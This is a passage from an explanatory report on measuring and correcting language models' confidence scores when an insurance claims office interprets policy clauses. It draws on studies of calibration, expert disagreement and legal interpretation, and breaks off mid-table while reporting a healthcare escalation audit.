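The $38 figure is too favorable. The published formula adds the costs of missed errors and reviews, then subtracts the cost of the errors that reviewers caught. The missed errors already exclude the caught ones, so the formula counts the saving twice. Without the subtraction, the reported figures imply a cost of about $123 for the meta-model, barely less than the cost with no reviewers, and about $224 for the single probability. A check at other prices does not resolve this, because it lists a lower total cost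 when a review costs 64% as much as an error than when it costs 40% as much, which is impossible if the same cases go to review.

The meta-model still outperforms the single probability after this correction. Both methods appear to have caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test, but the meta-model needed fewer than half as many reviews. Removing the answer probabilities from the meta-model generally raised costs the most. Removing stated confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%, so it also helps.

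This design needs token probabilities, which the office may be unable to get. Hayes and colleagues avoid this requirement by using Pinocchio, a small language model that reads the question and the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. It can also take labels naming the model that answered and the benchmark the question came from. They trained it on 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.863 with those labels and 0.813 without them, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. On 13 models absent from its training, its AUROC averaged 0.814. Its predicted probabilities were less reliable on unfamiliar models, but about 100 labelled examples corrected most of the error.

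Hayes and colleagues used benchmark questions with known answers. The set closest to insurance claims work tested professional reasoning, and the AUROC there was 0.775 on only 78 responses. Their set-up also cuts questions off after 1,500 characters, which would leave out most of an insurance policy. An office that wanted to use Pinocchio would first have to test it on its own disputes and probably retrain it.

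### Missing facts and gaps in the policy

The most useful idea in Bachar and colleagues' design is the pair of inconclusive codes, as a second claim shows. It is identical to Steve's except that the file does not record where the navigation device was. The office thinks there is a 60% chance that it was in the car. If it was, "covered" has a 0.72 chance of being correct; if not, the chance is only 0.02. Overall:

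0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.44

A phone call to the policyholder would move that figure to 0.72 or 0.02. A clause that expressly covered portable devices would raise the 0.72 almost to 1, but the total would still be about 0.6, because nobody would know where the device was. Sending both problems to the same queue wastes the adjuster's time on a missing fact that a phone call could supply, and leaves the unclear wording to cause the same problem in later claims.

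Some evidence suggests that matching the remedy to the cause works. Dong and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang, who measured individual uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. Both problems decreased when uncertain people received more context and those who disagreed deliberated. Applying one remedy to every case tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other.

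It is much less certain whether a language model can name the right cause. Bachar and colleagues showed that the codes helped reduce costs for some models, but that doesn't show that they named the right cause, and the models used the codes in fewer than 5% of cases. *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models struggled to identify why they were uncertain. A model may also assume a value for missing information without saying so, which models did 41.1% of the time in a study cited by *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In the second claim, the system might assume that the device was in the car and never use code 2.

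The office can test for this without relying on the code by running the claim once with the device in the car and once with it at home. If the reading changes, the missing fact matters and someone should call the policyholder. If the answer is still doubtful with every relevant fact filled in, the problem is probably in the clause or the model.

A policy may appear to have a gap because the prompt leaves out part of it. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large discussion forum, against three versions of the same rules. Given only the rules' headings, the audit model rated the opposite decision as also justifiable in 18.2% of cases. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, which included examples and exceptions. Before redrafting the clause, the insurer should check that the system has the whole policy and any guidance the adjusters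 use.

### Two meanings of uncertainty

Bachar and colleagues call missing evidence *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the case and remains however much the model learns. They call a policy gap *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that more information could remove.

Other researchers classify ambiguous rules the opposite way. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, treat text with several interpretations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) does the same for vague medical questions, and Lail for disagreement among experts. This usage fits the claims office better. If adjusters divide 7 to 3 over "accessories", further training may teach the system to predict the split, but it will not make the adjusters agree. Missing facts are different, because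 a phone call may supply them.

Bachar and colleagues' labels make some sense for a platform that can rewrite its policy but cannot recover a missing transcript. What counts as removable depends on who can act, so the office would do better to record the cause in plain words. That would also let it record a cause that neither code covers, in which the clause is clear and the file is complete but the model misreads them. For example, the model might overlook "while in or on the car". The remedy then is a better model or more training.

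Common uncertainty measures mix the effects of ambiguous questions and gaps in a model's knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even combining the measures did not distinguish the two, and that a separate ambiguity detector added useful information. The tests used factual questions.

Nikas and colleagues looked for signs of ambiguity in a model's internal activity, so their method requires access to that activity. They took the average difference between the activity on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites as a "direction" representing ambiguity, then retrained the model while discouraging changes in other directions. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this cut the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.54 to 0.09. Ordinary retraining cut it to 0.13, so most of the improvement did not depend on the ambiguity directions.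 They did not test the method on legal or policy rules, and they studied text with several distinct meanings, so it may do little for a borderline case of a vague word.

Lail's method separates disagreement among experts from ignorance of how they would divide, without needing access to the model's internals. The system predicts the experts' split, and a statistical model treats that prediction as a certain number of expert answers. Suppose the system predicts that adjusters would split 70–30 in favor of "covered", and this prediction counts as five answers: 3.5 for "covered" and 1.5 against. If ten real adjusters then divide 7 to 3, the totals become 10.5 and 4.5. The predicted split is still 70–30 and its entropy is still 0.88, but the part of that entropy due to ignorance of the true split falls from 0.13 to 0.05. The rest is due to disagreement among adjusters, which more answers cannot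 remove.

In the dice experiment, where Lail knew the true probabilities, the estimate of ignorance followed the model's actual errors and was almost unrelated to the true disagreement. Lail then tried the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When experts could label only a tenth of the pairs, choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels, which an office can do with a spreadsheet, worked about as well as choosing by estimated ignorance.

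Lail concludes that organisations should escalate cases where the model lacks knowledge, not those on which experts disagree. This is sensible when choosing which cases to label to improve a system, but it is a poor rule for deciding claims. Steve's case already has ten adjusters' answers on file, so it would be a low priority for further labelling, but someone still has to decide whether to pay him.

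## Measuring and correcting calibration when experts disagree

The office's scoring model gave Steve's claim 0.72, and the office acts only on scores of 0.80 or more. To interpret those numbers, the office needs to know how often past readings with similar scores were correct.

To find out, the office picks 1,000 closed claims at random, separate from the month of claims counted earlier. A panel of senior examiners, who normally audit the adjusters' work, decides each claim again without seeing the system's reading. A reading counts as correct if it agrees with the panel's decision. The adjusters' decisions would be poor labels because adjusters who saw the system's answer may simply have followed it.

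### The reliability table

Real scores take many values, and the office would sort them into bands. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the system gives only three scores:

| Score | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 785 | 0.785 | |

The system is overconfident at every level. A *reliability diagram* plots the share correct against the score, and perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. All three of these points would lie below it. With a threshold of 0.80, the office acts on 800 of these readings. The scores imply 70 errors among them, but the panel found 125.

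One likely cause is that the scoring model learned from the office's earlier decisions, which the panel doesn't always agree with. Overconfidence is common even without this mismatch. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the image and document classifiers of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated.

Expected calibration error condenses the table into one number by weighting each gap by the group's share of the claims:

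0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075

The scores are therefore off by 7.5 percentage points on average. This figure depends partly on how the office draws its bands. Errors can cancel out in a wide band that mixes scores that are too high with scores that are too low. A narrow band may contain so few claims that chance alone produces a gap.

The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between each score *s* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one:

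Brier score = average of (s − y)²

A reading scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 if it is correct and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the office's average is 0.157. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains that the measure rewards both calibration and ranking ability. A poor result therefore does not show which of the two is weak.

### Perfectly calibrated and useless

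If the office replaced every claim's score with 0.785, the system's overall accuracy, the expected calibration error would fall to zero. But no threshold could then separate the claims to escalate from the rest, as with the system that scored every reading 0.80. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe giving every case the same score in this way as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, and therefore warn against judging a correction by calibration error alone.

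The trick worsens the Brier score, which rises from 0.157 for the overconfident scores to 0.169. It also lowers AUROC, which measures ranking ability, from 0.71 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

An AUROC of 0.71 limits what any threshold can do. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with that AUROC, about the average in the studies it reviewed. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The office could not reach 5% at any threshold, because even its highest-scoring group is wrong 10% of the time.

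### Three ways to correct the scores

The usual corrections don't change the language model but learn a rule for converting its scores into new ones. Two of them adjust the log-odds of the score s, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and 2.94 for a score of 0.95. Both use the settings that make the recorded results most probable.

*Temperature scaling* divides z by a single temperature, T, and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The best value for the office's table is about 1.42, which gives scores of 0.89, 0.77 and 0.61. The lowest group's score is still too high because one temperature cannot fit all three groups. The method can still work very well. Guo and colleagues used it to cut one image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

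*Platt scaling* replaces z with az + b. For the office, a is about 0.87 and b about −0.37, which gives new scores of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.54.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula and fits a series of steps that never go down as the old score goes up, choosing the steps with the smallest squared error. If a higher-scoring group proves less accurate than a lower-scoring one, the method merges the two and assigns their combined accuracy to both. The office's groups are already in the right order, so the method returns the observed rates of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55.

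When the office adopts those three scores, the calibration error on its 1,000 claims falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.151. The error was bound to reach zero, because the office fitted the correction to the same claims. For a fair test, it should fit the correction on some of the claims and measure the error on the rest.

With the threshold still at 0.80, the office now acts on 500 readings instead of 800, and the number of wrong ones falls from 125 to 50. Steve's claim is still below the threshold. The office could have got the same result by keeping the old scores and raising the threshold to 0.90. Correction lets a manager see how often readings with a given score are right, but it does not help the system distinguish correct readings from wrong ones.

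*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) reports the same limit in language models tested on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate on African-language questions no higher than in English, it could answer 7.6% of them. Fitting Platt scaling separately for each language reduced the calibration error but did not change that percentage.

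Isotonic regression suits the office's tidy table, but it is risky when labels are scarce. If the 30 highest-scoring claims in a sample all happen to be correct, it gives that group a score of exactly 1, and no threshold will escalate such a claim. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this on 15 datasets and found that isotonic regression produced risky confidence scores on 11, compared with 6 for uncorrected scores and 3 for Platt scaling. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) likewise found that simple formulas needed few labelled cases, while isotonic regression needed many more.

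Berta and colleagues compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments. For yes-or-no questions, the three that did best on average, including Platt scaling, all applied simple formulas to the logarithms of the probabilities. On the largest group of tests, though, no method consistently beat leaving the scores alone. The experiments covered tables of data and images but not language models, so Platt scaling is a sensible but unproven first choice for the office.

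### What majority labels do to the correction

The corrected scores forecast the panel's decision. If the panel votes, that decision is a majority label, which hides how many examiners disagreed. Suppose the panel has five members and decided every claim in the middle group by three votes to two. The system agreed with the panel on 225 of those 300 claims, and so with three of the five examiners each time. On the other 75 it agreed with two. The chance that one randomly chosen examiner agrees with a reading in this group is therefore:

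(225 × 0.6 + 75 × 0.4) / 300 = 0.55

A score of 0.75 is right for the panel but 20 points too high for a single examiner, so someone whose claim goes to one examiner needs a score of 0.55.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, call the second kind of match *true-label calibration*, where the "true label" is the answer of one expert drawn at random. They argue that the usual corrections, when fitted to majority labels, make scores too high on exactly the cases where experts disagree.

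The reason lies in how temperature scaling chooses T. For each case it pays a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the system gave to the recorded answer. Take a dispute like Steve's, on which adjusters divide 7 to 3 in favour of "covered":

| Score for "covered" | Penalty if the label is "covered" | Average penalty over all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

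The penalty is smallest at a score of 0.70 when all ten answers are used, but with only the majority label it keeps shrinking as the score approaches 1. The same temperature applies to easy and disputed cases, and under majority labels the disputed cases always pull it down, which raises the scores. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the resulting temperature is lower than the one that fits the experts' answers. For one classifier of blurry photographs, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with all the answers. They also show that the error on a case should grow with the disagreement about it, as it did in all three combinations of model and data they plotted.

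Tao and colleagues isolated the effect in a toy experiment with points in three clusters. In the two outer clusters, every annotator would give the same label. In the middle one, 70% would give one label and 30% another, so the majority label was always the first. They trained a small neural network on majority labels, then applied temperature scaling fitted to the same kind of labels. Calibration appeared to improve when measured against majority labels, with the error falling from 3.25% to 1.11%. But measured against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution, the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. Platt scaling had almost the same effect.

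### Three remedies

Tao and colleagues offer a remedy for each of three situations, depending on which annotations an organisation has kept.

If it has every expert's answer, it can fit the correction to the share of experts who chose each answer. The version they recommend, Dirichlet-Soft, replaces the single temperature with a set of weights and offsets, so each answer's new probability can depend on the old probabilities of all the answers.

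If it has one expert's answer per case, it can fit ordinary temperature scaling to those answers as they stand.

If only majority labels survive, one method can soften them by taking some probability away from each and spreading it evenly over all possible answers. The amount taken is the model's average doubt about the majority label. With two possible answers and an average doubt of 20%, a claim labelled "covered" would become 0.90 "covered" and 0.10 "not covered".

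They tested the remedies on four datasets with two models each. The table gives the results for one model per dataset, as calibration error against the annotators' distribution:

| Data | Temperature scaling on majority labels | All answers (Dirichlet-Soft) | One answer per case | Softened majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry photographs | 4.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Sentence pairs | 10.6% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
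| Skin lesions | 17.0% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Skin lesions, tiny images | 22.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Across all eight combinations, Dirichlet-Soft cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling on majority labels, while softened labels cut it by 9% to 77%. Softened labels work only if the model's uncertainty resembles the experts' disagreement, and in the third row it did not.

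A more flexible correction did not help without better labels. When the researchers fitted the same weights and offsets to majority labels, the correction did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of the eight combinations.

The result for one answer per case matters most to an organisation with a small budget. In every combination, temperature scaling fitted to a single random answer came within 0.6 percentage points of temperature scaling fitted to the whole distribution. If examiners split 7 to 3 in favour of coverage on each of 100 claims, and a different random examiner decides each one, about 70 of the answers will be "covered" and 30 will not. The correction therefore settles near 0.70, even though each claim has only one answer. A majority vote on every claim would have produced 100 answers of "covered".

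The claims office could therefore use 1,000 examiner decisions on 1,000 different claims instead of having five examiners vote on 200. It would have to assign examiners at random, because if the strictest examiner decided all the claims for navigation devices, the scores for those claims would predict that examiner's opinion. It would also have to keep unusual answers rather than change them to match the office's view. But one answer per claim can't show which claims are disputed, or whether a difference is a mistake or a real disagreement, so the office should still have several examiners decide a smaller sample.

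Scores fitted to individual experts look too cautious when used to predict the majority's decision, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The office has chosen the panel's decision as its standard, so it keeps the scores of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55. Its staff should not, however, quote 0.75 as the chance that a single examiner would agree.

This evidence comes from images and sentence pairs, not rules, and the answers for both sets of skin images are synthetic, generated from dermatologists' typical rates of disagreement. The argument about penalties applies to any label on which experts disagree, including "covered". The size of the effect on insurance clauses or benefits rules is unknown, and it will be small where most disputes have an obvious answer.

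### Too few labels

The accessories clause produces 1,000 disputes a month, but a rarer clause might produce 20 a year. If the panel agrees with the system on 15 of those 20, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. In samples of that size, chance alone would create an average gap of nearly 8 percentage points between a perfectly calibrated score of 0.75 and the observed agreement rate, which is as large as the error in the office's main table.

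In Tao and colleagues' tests on photographs, about 250 labelled cases were enough to bring the error below 2% when using either individual answers or the full distribution of answers. More cases did not help temperature scaling on majority labels, because the labels themselves were the problem. For a rare clause, the office could pool labels from similar clauses, or escalate every claim until it has enough labels.

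### Right on average, wrong for one group

Pooling can hide large errors. Suppose the 300 claims in the middle group consist of 150 about child seats, of which the system got 135 right, and 150 about navigation devices, of which it got 90 right. The corrected score of 0.75 matches the group's average accuracy, but it is 15 points too low for child seats, where accuracy is 0.90, and 15 points too high for navigation devices, where it is 0.60.

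*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) searched for such pockets in 12 language models' answers to exam questions and to questions about which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Its method learns which inputs have similar calibration errors and averages the errors among them, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. In 18 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, calibration in the worst region was at least 6 points worse than overall. Those regions held 41% of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved the overall figures but were less dependable inside the regions, and often made scores worse where they had been good.

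A correction can also improve the average while making some individual cases worse. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to judgments about sentence pairs, fewer pairs had very large errors, but fewer had almost no error.

The stricter goal is *multicalibration*, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines as calibration within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. The office's list might include each common type of accessory and claims written in a second language. Separate corrections for each group can also improve the ranking, unlike a single correction for all claims. Once claims for child seats score 0.90 and those for navigation devices 0.60, the office can act on the first and escalate the second.

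However, every extra group needs its own labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested three ways of correcting scores within groups, using language models that grade other models' answers. The best one beat both general corrections in all 14 comparisons. The other two fell short mostly on the two smallest datasets. The office should start with one correction for everything, check the gap for each group that has at least about a hundred labels, and give a group its own correction only if its gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

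### When the cases or the rule change

Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as the cases it is later applied to. A claims office cannot count on that. If child seats fell from half of the middle group to a tenth, the group's accuracy would drop from 0.75 to 0.63, even with the same system and the same clause.

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives a legal example of a wrong assumption about the mix of cases. Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, had Claude Opus 4.8 score each paragraph of facts in 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. The method for combining the scores assumed a violation rate of about 90%, taken from the training data, so even a paragraph scored 0.70 for a violation counted as evidence against one. The calibration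 error was 0.46, compared with 0.16 when Saka averaged the paragraph scores. The wrong base rate explains only part of this difference, because the method also treated overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence.

An amendment to the rule is a more abrupt change. If the insurer's new policies cover only "equipment permanently fitted to the car", the panel's old answers about portable navigation devices no longer apply to them. Clearer wording makes correct readings easier, so the scores may be too low instead of too high, but the office cannot know without new labels. The panel can supply these without waiting for new disputes by deciding a few hundred old files again under the new wording. Until then, an adjuster should decide every claim under the amended clause. The old correction remains valid for policies sold before the change, so the office has to record which version of the clause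 each label belongs to.

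## How well models' confidence has held up on legal and policy texts

The claims office can check its confidence scores against its 1,000 labelled claims. Anyone choosing a model before collecting labels has to rely on published tests, and few of those use rules. Those few have revealed three faults in models' confidence.

*Instability* means the answer or score changes when someone rewords the question without changing the rule or the facts. *Overconfidence* means the scores are higher than the share of readings that are correct. *Insensitivity to disagreement* means the score stays close to 1 even when competent readers disagree.

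A model can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose a model gave "covered" a score of 0.99 on Steve's claim however the office phrased the question. Its confidence would be stable and its answer would match the majority label, but the score would not show that three of the ten adjusters disagreed.

### Judge Newsom's queries

The best-known argument for asking a model what a legal text means comes from two opinions that Judge Newsom wrote in 2024. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes both. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a homeowner sued a landscaper over a trampoline installed at ground level. The landscaper's policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it, and the insurer refused to defend the claim. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful. One definition required landscaping to be natural, which would exclude walkways and accent lights, and another required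 an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. ChatGPT's definition included both aesthetic and practical purposes and matched Newsom's intuition. The answer did not affect the result, because the landscaper had said in the insurance application that the work did not include playground equipment.

In *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier, without holding or tying him, had "physically restrained" him and so qualified for a longer sentence. The court held that he had, and Newsom agreed. Newsom also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The wording of the answers varied slightly, but the models consistently defined it as requiring bodily contact or a physical device, which is narrower than the court's reading. The consistency reassured Newsom somewhat, although repeating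 a question is a weaker test than rewording it.

Newsom consulted the models mainly because of the scale of their training data. He wrote in *Snell* that they train on "a mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and can therefore predict how ordinary people use words. In *Deleon* he made the more modest claim that models might be useful alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

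Purushothama and colleagues reply that training on a great deal of ordinary English does not enable a model to survey it. They think a model is more likely to imitate what people have written *about* words in dictionaries, textbooks and language forums. If they are right, ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" drew heavily on the kind of source that Newsom had already found unsatisfactory.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) criticises the wider practice of giving interpretive questions to language models. Purushothama and colleagues summarise its objection as two gaps. The reliability gap is that models do not always give consistent, reproducible answers. The epistemic gap is that even a consistent answer may not measure what ordinary readers understand. Researchers can test for both gaps if they have human answers to compare with the models' answers.

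### Nine ways of asking whether a loss is covered

Purushothama and colleagues ran the largest such test, using 138 insurance stories, including Steve's. Waldon and colleagues had already collected answers from 1,338 people, about 30 for each story. Purushothama's team gave the stories to 15 language models, ranging from the small and old GPT-2 to GPT-4. They asked each model how ordinary English speakers would understand the disputed word and whether the policyholder was covered, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

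The question came in nine versions. Some differed only slightly, such as by saying "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about cover. Two offered lettered options in opposite orders.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 stories, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine wordings.

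That figure makes the models look worse than they would in a claims office. A model that said "yes" to everything would count as answering "covered" to four of the seven yes-or-no wordings and "not covered" to the other three. Several models came close to this. On the plainest wording, six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 stories. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that the policyholder is not covered, were hard even for people. Four of the nine wordings accounted for 67% of the answers that departed from a model's own majority. But when the researchers set those four aside, the remaining five still produced a unanimous answer only 33% of the time.

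GPT-4 was much more consistent than the rest. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 stories, but it gave the same answer to all nine on only five stories.

GPT-4's probabilities were also the closest to people's answers. On its best wording, they accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who said "covered" (an R² of 0.60). Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.52, and no other model reached 0.30. The researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" for GPT-4. With that advantage, it predicted the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

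The fitted line also shows that GPT-4's certainty poorly reflected disagreement among people. The line predicts that roughly 80% of people said "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on that answer, and that roughly 30% still said "covered" when it put all its probability on "not covered". The mismatch was much worse in some individual cases. In one story, Belinda fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's probability for "covered" exceeded its probability for "not covered" by 0.85, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

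The researchers warn against treating these probabilities as confidence that an answer is correct. The claims office considered doing this when it got a score of 0.88 from the probability of the answer word. On this evidence, it was right to choose a method that also learns from past results.

Martínez reached a more favourable view of GPT-4 using questions from decided US cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that the model agreed with most lay readers on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where lay readers had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's consensus at least as well as the courts do. The two studies found similar accuracy, but Purushothama and colleagues object that a judge would have no reliable warning of which answers were wrong. An office that escalates doubtful cases could tolerate a model that is wrong a fifth of the time, but only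 if low confidence scores pick out many of the errors.

### Eight appeals and a hundred paraphrases

Scher compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges instead of the public. The study used eight cases decided between January 2023 and January 2025 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States. In each case, the court had said whether the disputed text was ambiguous. Scher gave the model 100 paraphrases of each case's legal question and asked it to answer with a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes").

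The score for a paraphrase was the sum of the five numbers the model was most likely to produce, each multiplied by its probability. If 100 had a probability of 0.7, 50 had 0.2 and 0 had 0.1, the score would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 80. Scher took averages near the middle to mean that the text was ambiguous and averages near either end to mean that it was clear.

By that test, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the court's majority in four of eight cases. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement with courts in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The majority found the text ambiguous in three of the eight, so a program that always answered "not ambiguous" would have agreed with it in five cases, one more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

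The study's design also contributed to at least two of the four disagreements. In one, the court held that "large capacity magazine" was ambiguous. Scher asked whether a pistol loaded with 17 rounds met the description, and the model answered 100 every time. The court and the model could both be right, because a vague phrase can still have clear cases. In another, the court relied on the rest of an extradition treaty and on similar treaties to interpret "charged with". Scher's question included none of that material, so the model's mixed answers were reasonable.

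The spread of scores within each case is more useful than the count of disagreements. Three cases illustrate the three faults:

| Case | Question | What the judges held | GPT-4 Turbo's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | Is waiting in a security queue at work "time of authorized attendance"? | Ambiguous | Clustered near 0, 50 and 100, with an average of 66 |
| *Paulson* | Does "on the date of the decedent's death" limit both "receives" and "has"? | Majority: clearly only "has"; dissent: ambiguous | Overwhelmingly "yes, both" |
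| *Gonzales* | Does "function or duty" mean only duties that an official cannot delegate? | Majority: clearly yes; a concurrence and a dissent: ambiguous | Never below 99.79 |

In *Buero*, the model's confidence was unstable. In *Paulson*, it was high for an answer that the majority rejected. In *Gonzales*, it was stable and the model's answer matched the majority's, but the confidence did not reflect the disagreement among the judges.

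The pattern in *Buero* is a particular problem for an office that uses a threshold. Suppose a claim for a dashboard camera scores 1.00 for "covered" under two-thirds of wordings and 0.00 under the rest. An office that averaged these scores would get 0.67 and rightly send the claim to an adjuster. But an office that asks only once sees complete confidence in either "covered" or "not covered", and acts on that answer.

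Scher adapted the method from a larger study by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who tested five contract disputes with about 2,000 paraphrases each. Scher reports that GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident in one answer and equally confident in the opposite answer to a slightly different version of the question.

Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed Choi's published figures and found that the instability was concentrated in a few disputes. They estimate that GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 3% of paraphrases in two of the five disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and 28% to 52% in the other two. All five were hard questions that had reached appeal courts. This uneven pattern suggests that sensitivity to wording could be a useful warning sign, since an office could escalate claims on which the model's reading changes.

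Arbel and Hoffman also noticed that Choi's two confidence measures gave very different results. In one dispute, the probabilities of the answer words implied that the verdict changed on at least 28% of paraphrases, while the confidence ratings implied at most 3.5%. A supplier that promises "stable confidence scores" should therefore say which kind it has tested.

### Whether scores reflect disagreement among people

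*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's answers with those of 26 models on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers generally fell within the range of human answers but varied less. They also favoured the government and corporations more than people's answers did. Model and human answers differed significantly on 19 questions, though the difference was extreme on only four.

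The narrower range matters if an office uses models to estimate how adjusters would split on a claim. If it asked ten models instead of ten adjusters about Steve's claim, all ten might answer "covered", and the office might conclude that the claim was easy. A lean towards corporations could also push models' readings of unclear clauses towards the insurer, and the office couldn't detect that by checking whether the models agreed.

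An earlier experiment by Arbel and Hoffman, which Scher describes, shows the same fault in how models read a single contract. They asked models to rate from 0 to 100 their confidence that a loan agreement allowed early repayment. Over many runs, the models' answer was that the agreement clearly did not allow it. But the court had held that the agreement was ambiguous, because its language could reasonably support more than one of the parties' interpretations.

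There is also evidence that a model can reproduce human disagreement with the right prompt. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play each of the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", using realistic demographic profiles. The distributions of simulated and real answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount. However, the study covers only one much-discussed word, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. The survey was also published years before GPT-4o, so its results may have been in the training data, a concern that Kruse addresses.

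Worked examples in the prompt may also help. Waldon and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on the insurance stories. Purushothama and colleagues report that it predicted more consensus than people showed, and that including a few examples reduced this overestimate. The claims office could try this by giving its system several old disputes with the adjusters' votes.

One model's answer can still be useful even if it does not represent a whole population. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged everyday questions of meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 24.1. Each model was about as good a guide to the average answer as a typical person. That may be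 enough when an office wants another opinion on a claim, but not when it wants to know how many adjusters would disagree.

### Confidence when the file is incomplete or contradictory

Most of these legal tests gave the model complete and consistent facts, which real files often lack. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' stated confidence responds when information is missing, out of date, contradictory or late.

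The researchers wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, such as a request to refill a prescription or a nurse's phone call about chest pain, and made ten versions of each, 400 in all. Some versions were complete and clear. In others, a crucial fact was missing, an old summary repeated superseded information, two sources conflicted, or a warning sign arrived after the request. The model had to decide whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or pass the case to a person, and it had to state its confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers compared each choice with a written policy.

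Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. These are the results on the 320 test cases when the prompt asked for honest, calibrated confidence:

| Model | Correct decisions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 39% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
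| Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

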